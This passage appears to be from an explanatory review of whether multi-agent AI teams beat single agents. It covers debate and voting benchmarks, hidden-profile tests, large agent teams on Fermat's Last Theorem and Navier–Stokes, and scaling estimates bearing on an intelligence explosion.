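Six of the audit's nine studies are themselves skeptical audits, so the selection leans towards skepticism. The nine also include Choi and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Kim and colleagues, so the audit partly counts the same evidence again. In this collection, teams scored on average 3.2 points below even a single answer, whereas the original debate and mixture-of-agents papers reported that teams did better. The audit is good evidence that weak baselines inflate results, but it doesn't show how often teams win in general.

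Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Debate among five copies scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference is well within the margin of error. But the debates ended with all five copies agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse, scoring about seven points below voting with the same number of tokens.

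*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on the same exam. The study ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions, varying the numbers of samples, agents, rounds and layers, and used up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. The single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. At comparable compute, debate therefore beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Every member of the mixture was a copy of the same model, so the gain didn't come from combining different models.

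The two studies measured budgets differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted tokens, including those the agents read. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. Because a model can read a long message much faster than it can write one, communication uses a smaller share of the budget when the budget is measured in time. Both measures are valid, but whether a team outperforms a single agent can depend on which one is used.

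The leads are also small. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, and each is the best of several configurations chosen using the same questions that produced the score, which favors methods with more settings to try. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the pattern recurs on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. They didn't test models trained to reason at length, for which Tran and Kiela found that thinking longer works well.

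In their experiments, voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size they tried. Unlike a vote, a model that reads all the answers might notice an error that most of them share. But a single answer from the 70B model scored 64.3%, while no arrangement of the 8B model scored above 53%, even when it used more computation.

### When each agent knows something different

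In most of these experiments, every agent started with the same question and the same facts, so agents could share their reasoning but no new evidence. Communication can help more when each agent knows something the others don't.

A hidden-profile task tests this. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Smith, and each knows a different good thing about Jones. Jones is the better candidate on the full evidence, but Smith looks better to each agent alone. A vote without discussion will therefore pick Smith, however many agents take part, and the group can choose Jones only by sharing what its members know.

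Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test with groups of four Claude agents, using decisions about hiring, investment and property. In 400 runs per model, the agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs. Groups of the other models did so in between 17% and 36% of runs, less than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once it was in one place.

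Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members often fail to mention what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. Performance improved with more capable models, which is encouraging for teams. This is compatible with the finding that more capable models benefit less from teams, because a capable model needs less help when it has all the relevant information but is better at getting help when it doesn't.

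The smaller test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a reason for caution about even modest gains. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four options. Each saw four shared facts that favored a wrong option and two of the six facts that pointed to the right one. Thirty votes without communication got 1% of the cases right, and debate got 18.2%, at nearly the same token cost. But when the experimenter replaced the agents' messages with messages from unrelated cases, the score rose even higher, to 24.8%, about what random guessing would achieve.

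The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking the false consensus. In the real debates, an agent that saw its four peers choose the same wrong option it had chosen switched only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages were irrelevant. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in 6% of cases. One copy of the same model, given the full evidence, scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, while the debate used about 23,600.

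## Large teams on long tasks

Most equal-budget comparisons use a handful of agents on questions that take minutes, so they can't settle Arora's objection that teams need bigger budgets to show an advantage. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI ran much larger teams on jobs that lasted days and used billions of tokens. The teams finished the jobs, but it is much less clear how much their size helped.

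### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages written for other mathematicians. A computer can check such a proof only if someone first rewrites it in a language like Lean, which requires every step to be spelled out, however obvious. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began leading a community effort to do this, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

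A team of Claude agents was the first to finish formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, in August 2026, and Anthropic published the proof in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents worked for 11 days, wrote about 6 billion tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean. They followed a known argument, which Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, identifies as a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof, so their job was to fill in an enormous number of details.

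The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work.

The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, the lab's platform for this kind of project. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent can split a hard statement into pieces, and the others can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each statement and proof has its own file, so agents don't edit the same text at the same time. Plain-English descriptions help agents find and reuse earlier results.

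The agents also corrected one another, according to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. Lean will reject a bad proof, but it won't stop an agent from spending a day trying to prove something false. On the third day, an agent gave up its planned route because another had found a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a step another agent had expected to take days relied on a theorem already estimated to take months. In these cases a good argument changed an agent's mind, which researchers had hoped to see more often in the debate experiments. Humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, though a researcher occasionally told the agents what to work on first.

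*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had done the job again without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They took 28.7 hours, wrote a third as many tokens as the earlier run (about 2 billion) and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was told to split the problem into parts and hand them out, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with Lean and its own copy of the project's files. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, and they submitted proofs to a common repository, where a grader checked them. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left, each with encouragement to keep going.

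The second team was about nine times faster, but it had a head start. Anthropic gave it the theorem, 59 milestones on the way to it, the definitions used in these statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a long proof, so the list probably saved the agents a lot of work. They also ran on a newer model. Given these differences, the two runs don't show how much the extra agents contributed.

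Smaller teams using the same model would make a better comparison. Martin mentions runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine, but more than half of them had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The results therefore reflect the machine's limits more than what 100 agents can do.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Unlike the Fermat teams, which rewrote an existing proof, OpenAI's agents found a new one. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

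The winning group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time.

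OpenAI began by trying every unsolved Millennium Prize problem, the questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a reward. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some of the groups working on the Navier–Stokes problem tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier version of the problem in about 50 hours. This version used the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The winning group received this kind of help. Partway through,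 OpenAI also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

Credit for the result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after learning of their work. OpenAI says it had heard a rumor but saw none of the work before its release.

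OpenAI does not describe testing whether one agent could have found the proof with the same budget, and it could hardly have run such a test. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent working at the same pace would need about a century to write as much. By the same calculation, a single agent would need a little over three years to write as much as the November Fermat team.

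OpenAI could more easily have tested 10,000 agents that never read one another's work. The agents it did test sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they apparently did most of their thinking alone. A few of those messages may still have been decisive, but only a comparison with isolated agents would show whether they were.

Isolated agents are a stronger baseline in mathematics than on an exam, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. A majority vote over 1,000 attempts would almost certainly fail. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and Lean will identify any correct proof. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, though, which is a good reason to push groups towards different approaches, as OpenAI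 did.

### Finding flaws and building games

Anthropic compared a team of 45 agents with a set of isolated agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team members shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, while the isolated agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The team found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21.

That lead of nearly 13 to 1 shrinks to about 3 to 1 per token, because the team used 27 million tokens and the isolated agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the isolated agents were not instructed to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token within the core code. But the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a developer who wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both.

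Missing a flaw in one project doesn't affect the search for flaws in another. For another experiment, Anthropic chose a task whose parts depended more on each other. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to human players, who could barely understand the interfaces. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them chief executive, hardly helped.

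The teams went wrong in different ways. Agents running the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Newer models seem to be getting better at teamwork, but their teams have not yet produced a game worth playing. Agents building a game also have no equivalent of Lean to check whether their work is good.

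Using identical agents also caused problems. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the project the same name. In one run of another test, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The members of Bostrom's copy clan would share a goal, but they might still obstruct each other by all trying to do the same thing at once.

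### What an extra agent is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate how much efficiency agents lose by working in a team. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord treats a swarm as another way to use more computing on a problem, and asks how many tokens a single agent would need to do equally well. Ord finds that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

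A team of N agents does as well as one agent given N^λ times as many tokens, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If λ were 1, the team would waste no tokens. Economists use the same parameter for human researchers and call it "stepping on toes", because people in a crowded field duplicate one another's work.

In Ord's example, a team of four needs about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each member therefore uses about half as many tokens as the single agent. Because the members work at the same time, the team can in theory finish in about half the time.

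The table extends Ord's rate to larger teams, on the assumption that every agent has the same token budget. One unit is one agent's budget.

| Agents (and units used) | Units one agent would need | Team's tokens relative to the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 to 25 | 4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 | 8 to 37 times |
| 10,000 | 81 to 625 | 16 to 123 times |

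At this rate, 1,000 agents do as well as one agent that uses 27 to 125 times as many tokens as each of them. The single agent would use at most an eighth of the team's total tokens but take 27 to 125 times as long. By this estimate, one agent could have finished the November Fermat run in about one to five months, and Navier–Stokes would take one agent between ten months and six years.

These are rough extrapolations that assume one agent can keep track of a huge project for months. Clark doesn't name the models or tests behind Ord's figures, and the only team size he mentions is four. A rate that holds for small teams could easily be too high or too low for a team of 1,000.

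Adding agents can speed up a task only so far if it contains a long chain of steps that must happen in order. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks in which each step can start only after certain earlier ones are complete, modelled on records of real searches for better ways to train AI models. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. If every step took equally long, one agent would need 723 turns, but no team could finish in fewer than 17, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. The greatest possible speed-up is about 43 times, whether the team has 1,000 agents or a million. A larger team could use its spare agents to try more variations in each layer, and might find a better result, but it wouldn't finish any sooner.

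### Speed, intelligence and the intelligence explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic than Ord. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed. They let a company solve many problems sooner, but the benefit on harder problems falls off very quickly and may stop. Naam finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

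The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against Naam's view, because a large team solved a very hard problem. It doesn't clearly refute him, since the team also had a new and much stronger model and produced one breakthrough rather than a series. But it shows that the distinction between speed and intelligence, which Bostrom also draws, can matter less in practice than it seems. Nobody would wait six years for one agent to finish a proof, so a team that takes four days can deliver results that a single agent in practice would not. Greater speed doesn't help, though, if the problem needs an idea that the model would never have.

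Ord and Naam may also disagree less about the evidence than it appears, because one measures gains in points and the other in tokens. Suppose a single agent gains ten points on a test each time its token budget grows tenfold. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a team gains five to seven points each time it grows tenfold. Going from one agent to 1,000 would then add 15 to 21 points, which looks small for 999 extra agents. But the same gain looks large when measured in tokens, because a single agent would need 27 to 125 times its original budget to match it.

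Both writers care about the numbers because of the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the better systems improve it faster, and progress keeps accelerating. If an advance let a company run ten times as many agents on the same chips, their research would go three to five times as fast, by Ord's estimate. Progress would then speed up if the next advance of that size were twice as hard to find, and slow down if it were ten times as hard. With a λ of only 0.1, ten times as many agents would speed up research by just 26%, so even a small increase in difficulty would cancel the benefit. Ord was disappointed not to find a low value, which would have made an explosion less likely. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks that returns could rise further as developers learn to make agents work together.

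Naam replies that the whole loop looks too weak, by a factor of roughly five to ten in his tentative estimate. He points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and adding agents doesn't relieve a shortage of chips. Naam accepts that there is less experimental data on large teams than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems could change his mind.
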